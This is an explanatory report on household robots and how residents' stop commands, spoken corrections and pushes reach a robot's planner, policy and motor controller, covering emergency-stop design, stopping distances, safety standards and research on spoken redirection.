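# Stopping, redirecting and retraining household robots: how people's corrections reach the machine, and whether people give them

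## Where a person can step in while a household robot works

A household robot is a machine that does physical tasks in a home. Some are a single arm on a wheeled base, and others are humanoids with legs and two hands. The home's residents rarely have any training in robotics, but they are usually the only people present when the robot makes a mistake. A feedback channel is any route by which a signal from a person reaches the robot and changes what it does. Examples include a stop button, speech, a push on the robot's arm, and recordings that the maker later uses to retrain the software. These channels differ a lot in how fast they act and how much they convey.

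Suppose a robot is clearing a kitchen table and has just rinsed a mug. The only free surface in its camera image is a closed laptop, which appears as a flat grey rectangle. The arm is already moving the dripping mug towards the laptop when a resident looks up.

If a household robot is moving a wet mug over a laptop, a person first needs to stop the arm. A stop signal only halts the robot. It is the simplest signal a person can give and has to work when everything else has failed, but it leaves the mug dripping above the laptop. To finish the job, somebody has to redirect the robot with a correction, a signal that tells it what to do instead, such as the words "put it on the rack" or a hand guiding the arm to the sink. Neither signal necessarily has any effect the next day. Preventing the same mistake next week requires retraining, in which the maker, or software on the robot, uses the event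 to change later behaviour.

How much a robot can learn when a person steps in depends on the signal it receives. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* discusses a similar case, a kitchen robot that reaches for the wrong object or is about to spill something. Roboticists have traditionally counted it as a failure when the user stops the robot or takes over its movements, but Bıyık argues that such an intervention is also evidence about what the robot should avoid. Some earlier algorithms gave the robot the same fixed penalty for every intervention, and others penalized the whole stretch of movement that led up to it. Neither rule identifies whether the resident objected to the laptop, the water or the speed of the arm, so the robot may end up putting fewer mugs on any table. Saying "Not on the computer" would clear up most of this, provided the words reach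 a part of the system that can use them.

### The layers between the camera and the motors

Current humanoids commonly divide control among three layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's version in some detail.

The top layer is a planner, which interprets the scene and any instruction and picks the next step, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". In Figure's system, the planner passes that step down as numbers that encode the goal, and it does not work out footsteps or arm movements.

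The policy sits below it. This program turns what the robot senses into its next movements, and is usually a neural network that engineers have trained on examples. Figure's policy takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the position of every joint, and it outputs a target for each joint 200 times a second. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short run of movements that the network computes all at once and the robot carries out before the network takes in new images. Chunks make motion smoother and give a large, slow network time to compute, but the robot briefly acts on old information as a result.

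The motor controller is the lowest of the three layers. Figure's controller runs 1,000 times a second, turns the joint targets into motor commands and keeps the robot upright. The company trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

The new version of Iron, a humanoid from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, divides control in the same way, into three levels for the body, quick responses and planning, according to Exame's *Robô humanoide da Xpeng* (2026). The middle layer may not last in its present form, though. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) removed the VLA and let a general-purpose AI model, OpenAI's GPT Astra, call on a small library of ready-made skills: walk to a place, pick up, put down, open a drawer. Their robot tidied a kitchen it had not been in before, with no training data from that room. The skill for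 putting things down takes a release point in the room as its target, so the mistake with the mug becomes a single wrong location chosen by the planner, which a sentence from the resident could plausibly change. A VLA has no such location inside it that anyone could edit.

Some robots have a safety circuit, separate from all three layers, that can cut or limit power to the motors whatever the software is computing. A person can trigger it with an emergency stop, which overrides everything else the robot is doing, or the robot's own sensors can trigger a protective stop, for instance when someone comes too close. Makers of home robots publish very little about this circuit. Figure names its three layers but no separate circuit. 1X, the Californian maker of the home humanoid NEO, writes in a press release, 1X (2026), that the robot's main computer runs AI for "safety-critical functions, perception,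 reasoning, and decision-making". Either company's robot might still have an independent circuit, but a buyer could not tell from these statements whether a stop would work after the main computer had crashed.

The table follows the resident's possible signals to the layer where each one enters.

| Signal from the resident | Where it enters | What happens to this mug | What happens to the next one |
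|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Safety circuit, or the main computer if there is no separate circuit | The arm halts with the mug in its hand | Nothing, unless software records the stop and someone trains on it |
| "Not there, on the rack" | Planner | A new goal, once the robot has finished or dropped the current chunk | Nothing, unless the system stores the instruction |
| A push on the forearm | Motor controller | The arm gives way, or pushes back towards its target | Nothing, unless software treats the push as a message |
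| Steering the robot through an app and headset | In place of the planner and the policy | The person sets the mug down | The recording can serve as a training example |
| Retraining on any of the above | The policy's or the planner's internal settings | Too late to matter | The robot may choose the rack |

The row for speech does not show one source of delay. Suppose the policy works in one-second chunks, and the resident's words reach the planner 0.2 seconds into a chunk. Unless the software can cut the chunk short, the arm keeps moving for another 0.8 seconds, on top of the time the resident spent speaking. At half a metre a second, the hand travels 40 centimetres in those 0.8 seconds, which is enough to reach the laptop. A high output rate does not remove this delay, because a policy can send 200 targets a second that were all fixed a second earlier.

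A push avoids that wait, but by default the controller works against it. The controller moves each joint toward a target, so it corrects for a hand on the forearm much as it would for a heavy mug. How easily a person can push the arm also depends on the hardware. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a "backdrivability" of 95%, a measure of how readily an outside force can move the joints. An arm that yields to a push is safer to touch, but it will still return to the laptop when the resident lets go unless something has changed at a higher level of control.

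NEO also has protections that work without a signal from anyone. The robot weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms), its body is soft, and covers keep fingers out of the joints. 1X gives it a score below 250 on the head injury criterion, a measure of how badly a blow would hurt a person's head. These features reduce the harm to a resident if the robot bumps into them, but they don't protect belongings such as the laptop, and a good share of household mistakes will involve damage to belongings.

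### What home robots do without help at the end of 2026

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025 and promised that the first robots would reach consumer homes in 2026. Buyers ordered the whole first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. On 30 April 2026 the company announced full-scale production at its factory in Hayward, California, but the robots were going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, and customer shipments were still "planned for 2026". On 3 November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and reported the chief executive's promise of deliveries within the year. No news report of a NEO arriving at a customer's home had surfaced by early December. Deliveries may have begun without publicity, or may begin before the year ends, but the only people publicly known to live with a NEO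 are 1X's own testers.

1X promises those first customers only "basic autonomy" on arrival, with more abilities over time. If the robot does not know a chore, the owner can book a session in which a remote operator, an employee who steers the robot from elsewhere, takes it through the task. In 1X's videos, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the product, NEO takes a mug from a person and carries it to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts dishes away by itself. It will not cook at first. Early demonstrations for journalists were much weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of the tasks on its own in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test. SMARTmania describes an early press test in which a person in a headset controlled every movement. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and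 it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. That test was a year ago and is little evidence of what NEO's software can do now, but it does show that the body was slow even under human control.

Figure provides better evidence on autonomy. Its Helix 02 software unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen in four minutes, performing 61 actions with nobody stepping in. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Helix 02 depended on data from the places where the robot would later work. Figure therefore tested its successor, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. The robot had to gather 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold towels so that the four corners nearly met, and make a bed. It had a minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and received no partial credit. It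 succeeded in 56% of attempts (237 of 420, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*), against 9% for an otherwise identical policy that was not pretrained on Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour.

This is a remarkable result for a machine in a stranger's bedroom, but the robot still failed in nearly half of all attempts. If each of three chores succeeded at that average rate, independently of the others, the robot would complete all three about one time in six. Figure also counted any run in which a person intervened for safety as a failure. That is the right way to measure what the robot can do alone but a poor way to judge a product, because a household would consider it a good run if one word from a resident saved the laptop and the robot then finished the table.

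Other makers are further from putting robots in homes. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027, delayed by problems with its hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Xpeng plans to start with its own showrooms in 2027 and, if that goes well, would consider homes one to two years later. Some San Franciscans can already hire a humanoid to clean their homes through Tau Robotics, which charges $60 an hour, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. But the same article cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026.

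In the next year or two, household robots will probably do a limited set of chores on their own, fail at them often, and have a remote operator available by appointment. At other times, the resident will be the person there to step in when the robot fails.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

Factories have used robots for decades and have good ways of handling their mistakes, but few of them work in a home. In ten months during 2025, an earlier Figure humanoid on trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, and BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for the trial, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A barrier removes most of the need for a fast correction, because a robot that goes wrong behind one usually damages a part rather than injuring someone.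 A household robot can't be fenced off if its job includes tasks such as taking a mug out of somebody's hand.

Homes also differ from one another. Beds stand at different heights and objects lie half hidden under other objects, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out, and a product in daily use would also have to cope with stairs, hot appliances, children and pets. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which describes a VLA built for unfamiliar places, treats this variety as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility. The person correcting the robot will therefore see many mistakes that its maker did not foresee.

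A factory operator knows where the stop button is and has learned what the machine looks like just before it goes wrong, while a resident without that training who sees an arm moving towards a table has to guess whether it will swerve. Lack of training also makes it harder for residents to teach the robot. Bıyık notes that adapting a general-purpose robot model to a new task usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, most of them by remote control, and that people without technical skills can't provide these.

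Several people may also share the home with the robot. Two adults may disagree about where wet mugs belong, a small child may shout "stop" for fun, and a guest may never have seen the robot before. NEO's owner can steer it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset, so the person correcting it may not be in the building, while someone standing next to it may have no authority over it.

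The most awkward difference is attention, because people buy a household robot so that they can do something else while it works. Figure's dishwasher run averaged one action every four seconds. A resident who wanted to catch the one wrong action among the 61 would have to watch for the full four minutes, and emptying the machine by hand might have been easier. Bıyık writes that the user will "instinctively intervene" when the robot is about to spill something, which is plausible if the user is watching. A resident who is on the phone in the next room finds the laptop wet afterwards, when it is too late to stop or redirect the robot and the only feedback they can still give is for retraining.

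## Making the robot stop safely

A resident who looks up in time will want the arm to stop at once. The maker's design choices determine what the robot then does with its motors, its legs and the mug, and some of those choices would put the mug on the laptop sooner than the original mistake would have.

### What "stop" does to the motors

The simplest way to stop a robot is to cut power to its motors. A software fault can then no longer move the arm, but the motors also stop holding it up. Some robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power goes. A light household arm that is built to yield to a push and has no such brakes will sag onto whatever is below it.

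A more controlled stop uses the motors to slow the arm, then cuts the power once it is still. The motors can also stay on to hold the arm in place. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, calls the immediate cut category 0, the cut after slowing category 1 and the powered hold category 2. It allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A robot with live motors can start moving again if something else goes wrong.

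A "pause" button in a phone app may only stop the planner from issuing further steps. The policy then finishes its current action chunk, and the controller keeps the robot balanced. That is enough for a resident who wants quiet during a phone call, but the button does nothing if the main computer has frozen.

The robot can instead retreat to a pose its maker considers safe, such as arms folded or sitting down. The humanoid in *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) retreats when a person switches it to a new task. Its control system stores the robot's recent movements and plays them backwards until the robot is in its starting pose. This is reasonable because the arm has just passed through that space without hitting anything. But the robot keeps moving when the person may want it to be still, and somebody may have put a hand in the way since.

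A stop's trigger and purpose are separate from what the motors do. The table gives the usual arrangement for the three kinds of stop a household robot needs.

| | Emergency stop | Protective stop | Ordinary stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A person who sees danger | The robot's own sensors | A person who wants the robot to wait |
| What the motors do | Lose power, at once or after slowing | Slow down and hold, while the safety circuit checks that nothing moves | Slow down and hold |
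| How work resumes | Someone releases the button, then gives a separate command to start | Sometimes without help, once the person has moved away | A word or a tap |

The emergency stop depends on the robot also having a reliable ordinary stop that is at least as easy to reach. Residents will want to stop the robot many times a day for routine reasons, such as a phone call or someone needing to get to the sink. If the emergency button is the only control that works every time, they will press it for all of these, and each press may leave the robot collapsed on the kitchen floor until someone resets it. Some residents will put up with that, and the maker won't be able to pick out the real emergencies from the routine stops in the log. Others will find the button a nuisance and press it less, including when they should, and people may already be reluctant to press it.

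### Why cutting the power can bring the robot down

An arm on a wide wheeled base stays upright when its power is cut, but a two-legged humanoid falls. A committee at ISO, the international standards body, is drafting rules for such machines. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, makes the same distinction in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) and names falling after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the rules must address.

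NEO weighs 30 kilograms, and a fall from standing would release roughly 220 joules (30 × 9.8 × 0.75), the energy of a five-kilogram weight dropped from four and a half metres. This assumes that its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor when it stands and 15 centimetres when it lies down, which are reasonable guesses for a robot of roughly human height. A soft body spreads the impact but does not remove it. With joints that offer little resistance, the robot could be on the floor in about half a second, too fast for a toddler next to it to get clear.

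Four-legged robots also collapse when their motors lose power, because their knees fold. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, therefore has two levels of emergency stop, according to the company's developer documentation. One cuts power to the motors immediately, while the other has the robot settle to the ground before cutting power.

Settling first is the better default for a legged robot in a home, but it takes time, and the joints stay powered throughout. If the robot's hand has trapped a child's fingers against a cupboard, two more seconds of force is a long time. The maker could have the robot cut power to its arms at once while its legs lower the body, provided the safety circuit can control arms and legs separately. If the child is lying at the robot's feet, though, the robot should stand still with its legs powered rather than collapse or sit down. No single behaviour suits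 every emergency for a two-legged robot. A wheeled base avoids most of these problems, which is a point in its favour for the first robots that go into homes.

### What happens to the thing in its hand

Most household mistakes happen with something in the gripper, so stopping the robot also means deciding what its hand should do. The best evidence on this comes from *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a simulation study. The researchers started with policies that could already do household-style tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack or turning on a stove, and tried to train them not to do one particular task while keeping their other skills. They used OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA model, and simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard test collection.

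Earlier work had mostly tested such training from the start of a task, checking whether the robot carried out a forbidden instruction. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested it partway through a task. They let the original policy begin each of eleven forbidden tasks, then handed control to the retrained one, either ten control steps after the gripper first closed or halfway from there to completion. They ran each task from up to 40 new starting positions.

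Some retrained policies that reliably declined to start a task still finished it when they took over partway through. One that had learned to return the arm to its home position never turned on the stove when the test began from the start, but it did so in 97.5% of runs when it took over early in the task and in every run when it took over midway. The training had evidently taught it what to do in the opening scene but not when the hand was already at the knob. In another task, the same policy never placed the forbidden bottle on the rack, but 65% of midway takeovers involved a physical incident, a category that includes dropping the object. Measuring only task completion would miss these incidents.

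Methods that only punish the forbidden behaviour did worse in another way, because a robot that has learned only what to avoid may still do something violent. One of these methods increased the policy's error on recordings of the forbidden task. After takeover, the task was completed in only 12.2% of runs, but in every run the policy sent the arm commands at the limit of what the controller accepts. On the tasks where the robot was holding an object, the object ended up an average of 64 centimetres from where it had been at takeover, compared with 29 centimetres under the original policy, which was carrying it to its destination. The retrained policy could no longer do any of its permitted tasks.

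The researchers' own method teaches the robot to hold still instead of doing the forbidden task. They took recordings of that task and replaced the correct movement at every moment with no arm movement and no change to the gripper. They then trained the policy on these altered recordings and on unaltered recordings of the permitted tasks, giving the two sets equal weight.

The arithmetic of "don't move" shows why holding still is a command in its own right. A policy of this kind does not output movements in centimetres. It outputs numbers on a scale from −1 to 1, where the ends of the scale stand for nearly the lowest and nearly the highest value in the training data. On that scale, no movement is

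h = 2 × (0 − low) / (high − low) − 1.

If the recorded forward movements mostly ran from −2 to +3 centimetres per step, and that range is scaled to between −1 and 1, no movement becomes 2 × 2/5 − 1 = −0.2. A policy that output 0 would move the hand forward half a centimetre per step, or four centimetres over one of its eight-step action chunks.

With this training, completion of the forbidden tasks after takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and none of the runs included a physical incident. With the alternatives the researchers compared, the robot finished the task in 11.6% to 50.6% of runs. The robot also kept most of its other skills. Its success on permitted tasks fell from 99.2% to 96.9% in one group of tasks and by about one percentage point in the other two. The altered recordings had to cover the whole movement. When they came only from before the gripper closed, the policy still refused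 to start the task, but after takeover it finished the task in nearly every run. The same number of examples, spread over the whole task, reduced completion to 0.6%.

These numbers are impressive, but the zero for incidents should be read with caution. Before training, the researchers tested a scripted hold, a few lines of code that command no movement, and kept only tasks in which it prevented both completion and accidents, so holding was already known to work on every task in the study. They also trained each policy only once and did not use a real robot. The hold also weakened over time. When the researchers doubled the observation period after midway takeovers in one group of tasks, completion rose from 6.9% to 9.4%. All of these completions came from a single task, moving a bowl that stood between a plate and a small dish. By the end, the gripper was still touching that bowl in only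 32.5% of runs.

After takeover, the held object drifted less under the scripted hold (0.6 to 2.4 centimetres) than under the trained policy (1.5 to 4.8 centimetres). Nobody in the study presses a stop button, so the policy has to detect from its camera and the instruction that it should hold. When a resident has already asked for a stop, the robot doesn't need to detect anything, and the safest design bypasses the neural network and runs the script. Trained holding is better treated as a backup for mistakes that no person catches.

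Holding still is also the wrong response to some mistakes. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, somebody moved the cup while a Galaxea AI robot was pouring a drink. According to Lucia (2026) in TechNode, the robot turned the pitcher upright, moved the cup and went on pouring. A robot that froze would have emptied the pitcher onto the table. Liu, Wang and colleagues accept that an unstable object, or a contact already under way, may call for a controlled movement such as putting the object down or drawing back. The wet mug is a mild case, in which moving the hand a short way back along its path would be better than holding still.

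If an emergency stop cuts power, the robot can't use its motors to keep hold of an object. Some grippers keep their grip because their gears lock when the motor stops. A soft, easily moved hand may open and drop a mug. A buyer can find out which kind of hand a robot has by asking the maker what happens to a full glass when someone presses the emergency stop.

### How the signal reaches the robot

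A button on the robot's body can connect to the safety circuit with no software in between. To press it, though, a resident has to walk up to a moving machine that may be about to fall or swing an arm. A button on a wristband or a wall avoids this, but it needs a radio link and a charged battery, and a wristband can get lost. An app works from another room or another city, but the user has to unlock a phone, go through a menu and have a network connection. Grabbing the robot's arm takes no equipment, but only someone within arm's length can do it, and the robot has to distinguish a grab from a bump against a chair.

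A spoken "stop" is the most natural trigger, since a guest who has never seen the robot will shout it without instructions. VITA-E tests spoken stop requests on a real robot, a Fourier GR2 humanoid. A robot that runs one large model usually cannot listen while the model is computing movements, so Liu, Fu and colleagues ran two copies side by side. One copy controls the current task while the other watches and listens. When the listening copy interprets a sentence as a request to stop, it outputs a special code that interrupts the working copy and sends a final halt command to the robot.

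The unmodified language model had never responded correctly to a request to stop. The researchers trained it by inserting "Stop!" at random points in recorded tasks, with the halt code as the correct answer. After training, the robot stopped in 30 out of 30 trials, let people interrupt its speech in 30 out of 30, and switched to a new task in 28 out of 30.

Thirty trials are too few to certify a safety function. A system that missed one stop in twenty would have about a one-in-five chance of passing all 30. The researchers write that motion stops instantly but give no measured stopping time. The 2.26 seconds in their results is the average delay before the robot's spoken answers, not a stopping time.

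The failures at switching tasks suggest that the robot is more likely to miss a correction that doesn't use the word "stop". In those runs, the model mistook a new instruction for conversation and replied aloud while continuing the old task. A resident who sees the mug above the laptop may well shout "Careful!" or "No, the computer!", and a robot that mistakes this for conversation would reply and still put the mug down on the laptop.

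VITA-E's voice stop also depends on the same kind of model that makes the mistakes. A server runs both copies of the model and sends commands to the robot, so if the server crashed or the connection broke, the voice stop would fail along with everything else. Alongside the model, a maker could add a small, separate program that listens only for "stop" and a few similar words, running on its own chip with a direct line to the safety circuit. That program would be more robust, though it would understand less.

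The spoken stop should be designed with false alarms in mind, because the robot will sometimes hear "stop" from a television or a child playing. If the word only makes the robot slow to a stop and hold its position, a false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds. If the word cuts the power, a false alarm could make the robot fall. It is therefore sensible to let anyone in the room trigger an ordinary stop by voice, and to cut the power only with a button that is hard to press by accident. But if the robot has pinned someone who can't reach a button, a shout should make the arm relax instead of holding firm.

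### How far the hand travels before it stops

While the person notices the mistake and acts, and the robot works out the signal, the arm keeps moving at full speed. It covers a little more distance while it brakes:

distance = speed × (noticing + acting + responding) + speed² / (2 × braking)

The figures in the table are illustrative. The hand moves at half a metre a second, as in the earlier example, and travels another 5 centimetres while braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. The person is already watching and needs 0.7 seconds to see that the mug is going to the wrong place.

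| Trigger | Time to act | Time for the robot to respond | Distance the hand travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button already in the person's hand | 0.3 s | 0.05 s | 58 cm |
| Grabbing the arm | 0.6 s | 0.05 s | 73 cm |
| Saying "stop" | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 90 cm |
| Saying the robot's name, then "stop" | 1.4 s | 0.6 s | 140 cm |
| Button on the robot, a few steps away | 2 s | 0.05 s | 143 cm |
| App on a phone in a pocket | 5 s | 0.3 s | 305 cm |

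Perfect brakes would save only 5 of the 90 centimetres in the table's row for a spoken "stop". Halving the hand's speed would cut that distance to 44 centimetres, so slowing down near a laptop or a person helps more than any improvement to the brakes. The table also shows a drawback of wake words, the names or phrases that a voice assistant waits for before it starts to listen. They reduce false alarms, but in this example saying the robot's name adds half a metre to the distance. A designer could reasonably require a wake word for every command except "stop".

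Even with the fastest trigger, the hand travels more than half a metre before it stops. If the mug starts 40 centimetres from the laptop, a resident can't stop the hand in time to protect the laptop at this speed, unless something reveals the mistake before the hand starts moving. Stopping the robot through an app takes longer. Figure's humanoid averaged one action every four seconds in its dishwasher run, so a stop that takes six seconds would usually arrive after the wrong action was over. Anything closer than about half a metre has to rely on the robot's own protective stop, which triggers far more readily for people than for computers.

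### A robot that would not stop

On 20 August 2026, news outlets reported that a humanoid at the same Beijing conference had gone out of control in front of visitors. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), the robot fell onto its back during a demonstration and began to thrash its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to hold it down and seemed to struggle to turn it off. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), which relies on a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest, also describes staff from the robot's stand failing to calm it.

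The videos show the robot thrashing, but the cause is much less certain. NDTV writes that the robot's remote-control connection "reportedly failed", and the social media post it reproduces is worded just as cautiously. RIA Novosti does not mention a lost connection. Neither outlet names the maker or quotes an explanation from it. The videos do show that people standing next to the fallen robot, who presumably knew it well, could not switch it off quickly, and a resident would have done no better.

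If the connection did fail, a standard precaution was missing or did not work. A remotely controlled robot can be built to stop when it no longer receives a signal that its controller sends several times a second. On Spot, according to Boston Dynamics' developer documentation, the program responsible for the emergency stop has to check in at regular intervals, or the robot stops. A robot that stops only on command is most dangerous when the connection is lost, because no command can reach it. Any home robot steered by a remote operator should have this precaution, because home internet connections often fail.

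Cutting the power would also have been the right way to stop the robot in this case, because it was already on its back and could not fall. Sensors that measure the body's angle could cut the power automatically once a robot has been lying down for a second or so. The system would need an exception for a robot that is deliberately getting up, which is probably one reason makers don't switch off every fallen robot. A stop button on the chest or back is easy to reach when a humanoid is standing, but nearly useless when it is kicking or lying on the button.

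### What standards and law require

ISO 13482 is the safety standard that covers robots in the home. The edition in force dates from 2014, years before anyone controlled a robot with a VLA. It treats the emergency stop and the protective stop as separate functions, so a maker that follows it cannot substitute the robot's own sensors for an emergency stop button. The edition's successor, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers robots for personal and professional use and sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots. ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025, but the draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026.

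The committee that Franklin described is working on ISO 25785-1, the first standard specifically for robots that must balance. The project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028. The standard will not apply in homes, because ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For consumer and household robots, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. The new standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. The robot in Beijing, which was at a public exhibition and apparently under remote control, would have been excluded on both counts. Another ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to set out what industrial and service robots have in common, but it was still a working draft in April 2026.

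Standards are voluntary, though Franklin points out that companies have little choice but to follow them once customers or regulators ask for certificates. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is binding law. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

Its stop requirements, in Annex III, closely match the distinctions in this section. A machine must have an ordinary control that brings it safely to a complete stop, after which the motors concerned must lose power. If the work calls for a stop with the power on, the machine must monitor that it stays still. Most machines must also have an emergency stop that is easy to see, quick to reach, works in every mode and creates no additional risks. Releasing the button may allow a restart but must not cause one. The emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary, so a legged robot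 could sit down before losing power.

Under the Regulation, a loss of power or of the connection to a communication network must also not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding. This rules out a hand that opens when the battery dies and a robot that thrashes when it loses its remote connection.

It is less clear whether these rules bind makers of household robots. The Regulation excludes household appliances that EU law on electrical and radio equipment already covers. A robot vacuum cleaner plainly belongs in that group, but a 30-kilogram humanoid that carries hot pans and can fall on a child is harder to classify. The standards catalogue Genorma links the European draft of ISO 13482 to both the old Directive and the new Regulation, which suggests that at least some service robots count as machinery.

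## Redirecting the robot by speech

Suppose a robot is carrying a sliced tomato towards the dog's bowl instead of the salad bowl, and a resident says, "No, the other bowl." The robot has to turn the sound into text, decide that the text is a correction and not part of a conversation, work out which bowl "other" means, replace the step it is carrying out, and then resume the rest of the job. A mistake in any of the first four steps can put the tomato in the dog's bowl or another wrong place.

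### Hearing a correction and recognising it as one

Most current systems start by transcribing the speech. *ExpressMM* (2026), a control system for a mobile robot that gestures as it works, sends the transcript, the camera's view and the conversation so far to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model returns a new list of actions, which replaces the rest of the old one.

In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues timed spoken instructions to a wheeled robot with one arm that scratched, fed and washed older adults. The robot's movement changed an average of 1.7 seconds after the person finished a sentence. The arm also kept moving while the person spoke, because the transcription service returned nothing until the sentence was over. The researchers had limited the hand to 10 centimetres a second, so it could move about 10 centimetres during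 a one-second sentence, compared with 50 at half a metre a second.

In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the person says "stop" before giving the correction. The robot has to react quickly only to that one word, so the slower language model has time to process the rest.

Speech recognisers generally make more mistakes with accents that are rare in their training data, and more still with speech slurred by a stroke or Parkinson's disease. People with those conditions have some of the strongest reasons to want a household robot. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing such users. Their 18 participants were 74 to 90 years old and could all redirect the robot by voice, but they lived independently, and the researchers do not report how often the transcription was wrong. Most other studies of spoken corrections used university students or the researchers themselves, who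 often typed, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well a robot would understand a resident with impaired speech. A maker would need to test with such residents and give them another way to redirect the robot.

Once the robot has recognized the words, it has to work out whether they are a correction or a new task. "Put the tomato in the other bowl" could be either. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, built a system that looks for eleven expressions people use when they correct themselves, including "no", "sorry", "wait", "oops", "I mean" and "actually". These words also appear in sentences that aren't corrections, such as "Wait for me to give you the block", so the system also checks whether the new sentence shares its structure with the speaker's previous one.

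The researchers compared the system's interpretations with those of 30 people in an online survey, who clicked on a picture to show what they thought an instruction meant. The system and the participants agreed on 997 of 1,080 choices. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for pairs such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where the listener has to decide whether to undo the first movement before making the second. The survey used written text, so errors in hearing could not affect the results.

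Many corrections, such as "maybe a different one", contain none of the eleven expressions, and a language model that judges from context will catch more of them. The robot can also mistake other conversation for a correction, since two adults discussing a recipe may well say "no, the other one" within earshot. Acting on a false correction puts the tomato in the wrong place, so the robot should require more evidence before it acts on a correction than before it stops. One way is to accept corrections without a wake word only for a few seconds after someone has said "stop". Wang and colleagues' robot paused for every remark it picked up, which worked in the empty apartment used for the study but could keep a robot standing still for much of a family dinner.

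### Working out which bowl, and what happens to the old plan

A robot can follow a correction like "the other bowl" only if it keeps track of which bowl it was heading for, and early systems often did not. The system in *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) interpreted each correction on its own, and the paper reports that it could not handle "no, the other way" or "undo that". Thierauf and colleagues' system searches back through the conversation and replaces one part of the earlier instruction. If the first instruction was "pick up the block from the beta table" and the correction is "actually, use the alpha table", the software labels "the alpha table" as a location, finds the location in the first instruction and replaces it with the new one.

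Language models can do this more flexibly if they receive the right context. Wang and colleagues' model is given the planned movement and the last exchange with the person, so it can interpret "a little bit more" or "undo that". The best evidence on how well models interpret interruptions during housework comes from *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 484 commands to a virtual robot in simulated homes. For each command, the model received a list of the objects under discussion, the object in the robot's hand, and the previous plan with each step marked as done, failed or not attempted. It then had to write the new plan.

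Two models, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and a small open model from the Qwen3 family, each got 50% of the interruptions exactly right when their instructions included ten similar examples. For new commands given after the robot had successfully finished a job, they got 74% and 71% right. After a failed step, they got only 42% and 30%. A mistake the older GPT-4.1 made during data collection shows what goes wrong. The robot was holding an egg on its way to the counter when the user typed, "actually take it to the pot", and the model planned to pick up the egg again.

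These figures are probably too low for a current robot. The researchers chose small models because a language model has to run at every turn of the conversation, and they marked a plan wrong if any action or object differed from the reference, even if the plan would have worked. There were only 39 interruptions and 38 commands after failed steps. But the test was easier than a real kitchen in some ways, since the four people giving commands were the study's co-authors, they typed their words, and the simulator paused after every action so they could interrupt.

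The researchers' most useful finding concerns the last step, resuming the job. They let the models write a short label meaning "continue the old plan from here" instead of copying out the remaining steps, which ordinary software then filled in. Without the label, accuracy on interruptions fell from 50% to 24% for gpt-5-mini and was 21% for the Qwen model. Many of the errors therefore came from reproducing the old plan rather than from misunderstanding the person. A designer should keep the plan in conventional software and ask the language model only for the change.

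People sometimes correct a robot after it has already altered something. Thierauf and colleagues tested this with an arm that packed meals. The person asked for meal three, the robot put a soda on the plate, and the person then said, "Deliver a meal number one instead." The planner compared the plate with the new goal, and the robot removed the soda, which did not belong, and started on meal one. This works for anything the robot can reverse, but a tomato put in the dog's bowl by mistake should not be moved to the salad, so a household robot also needs to judge when to leave a mistake where it is.

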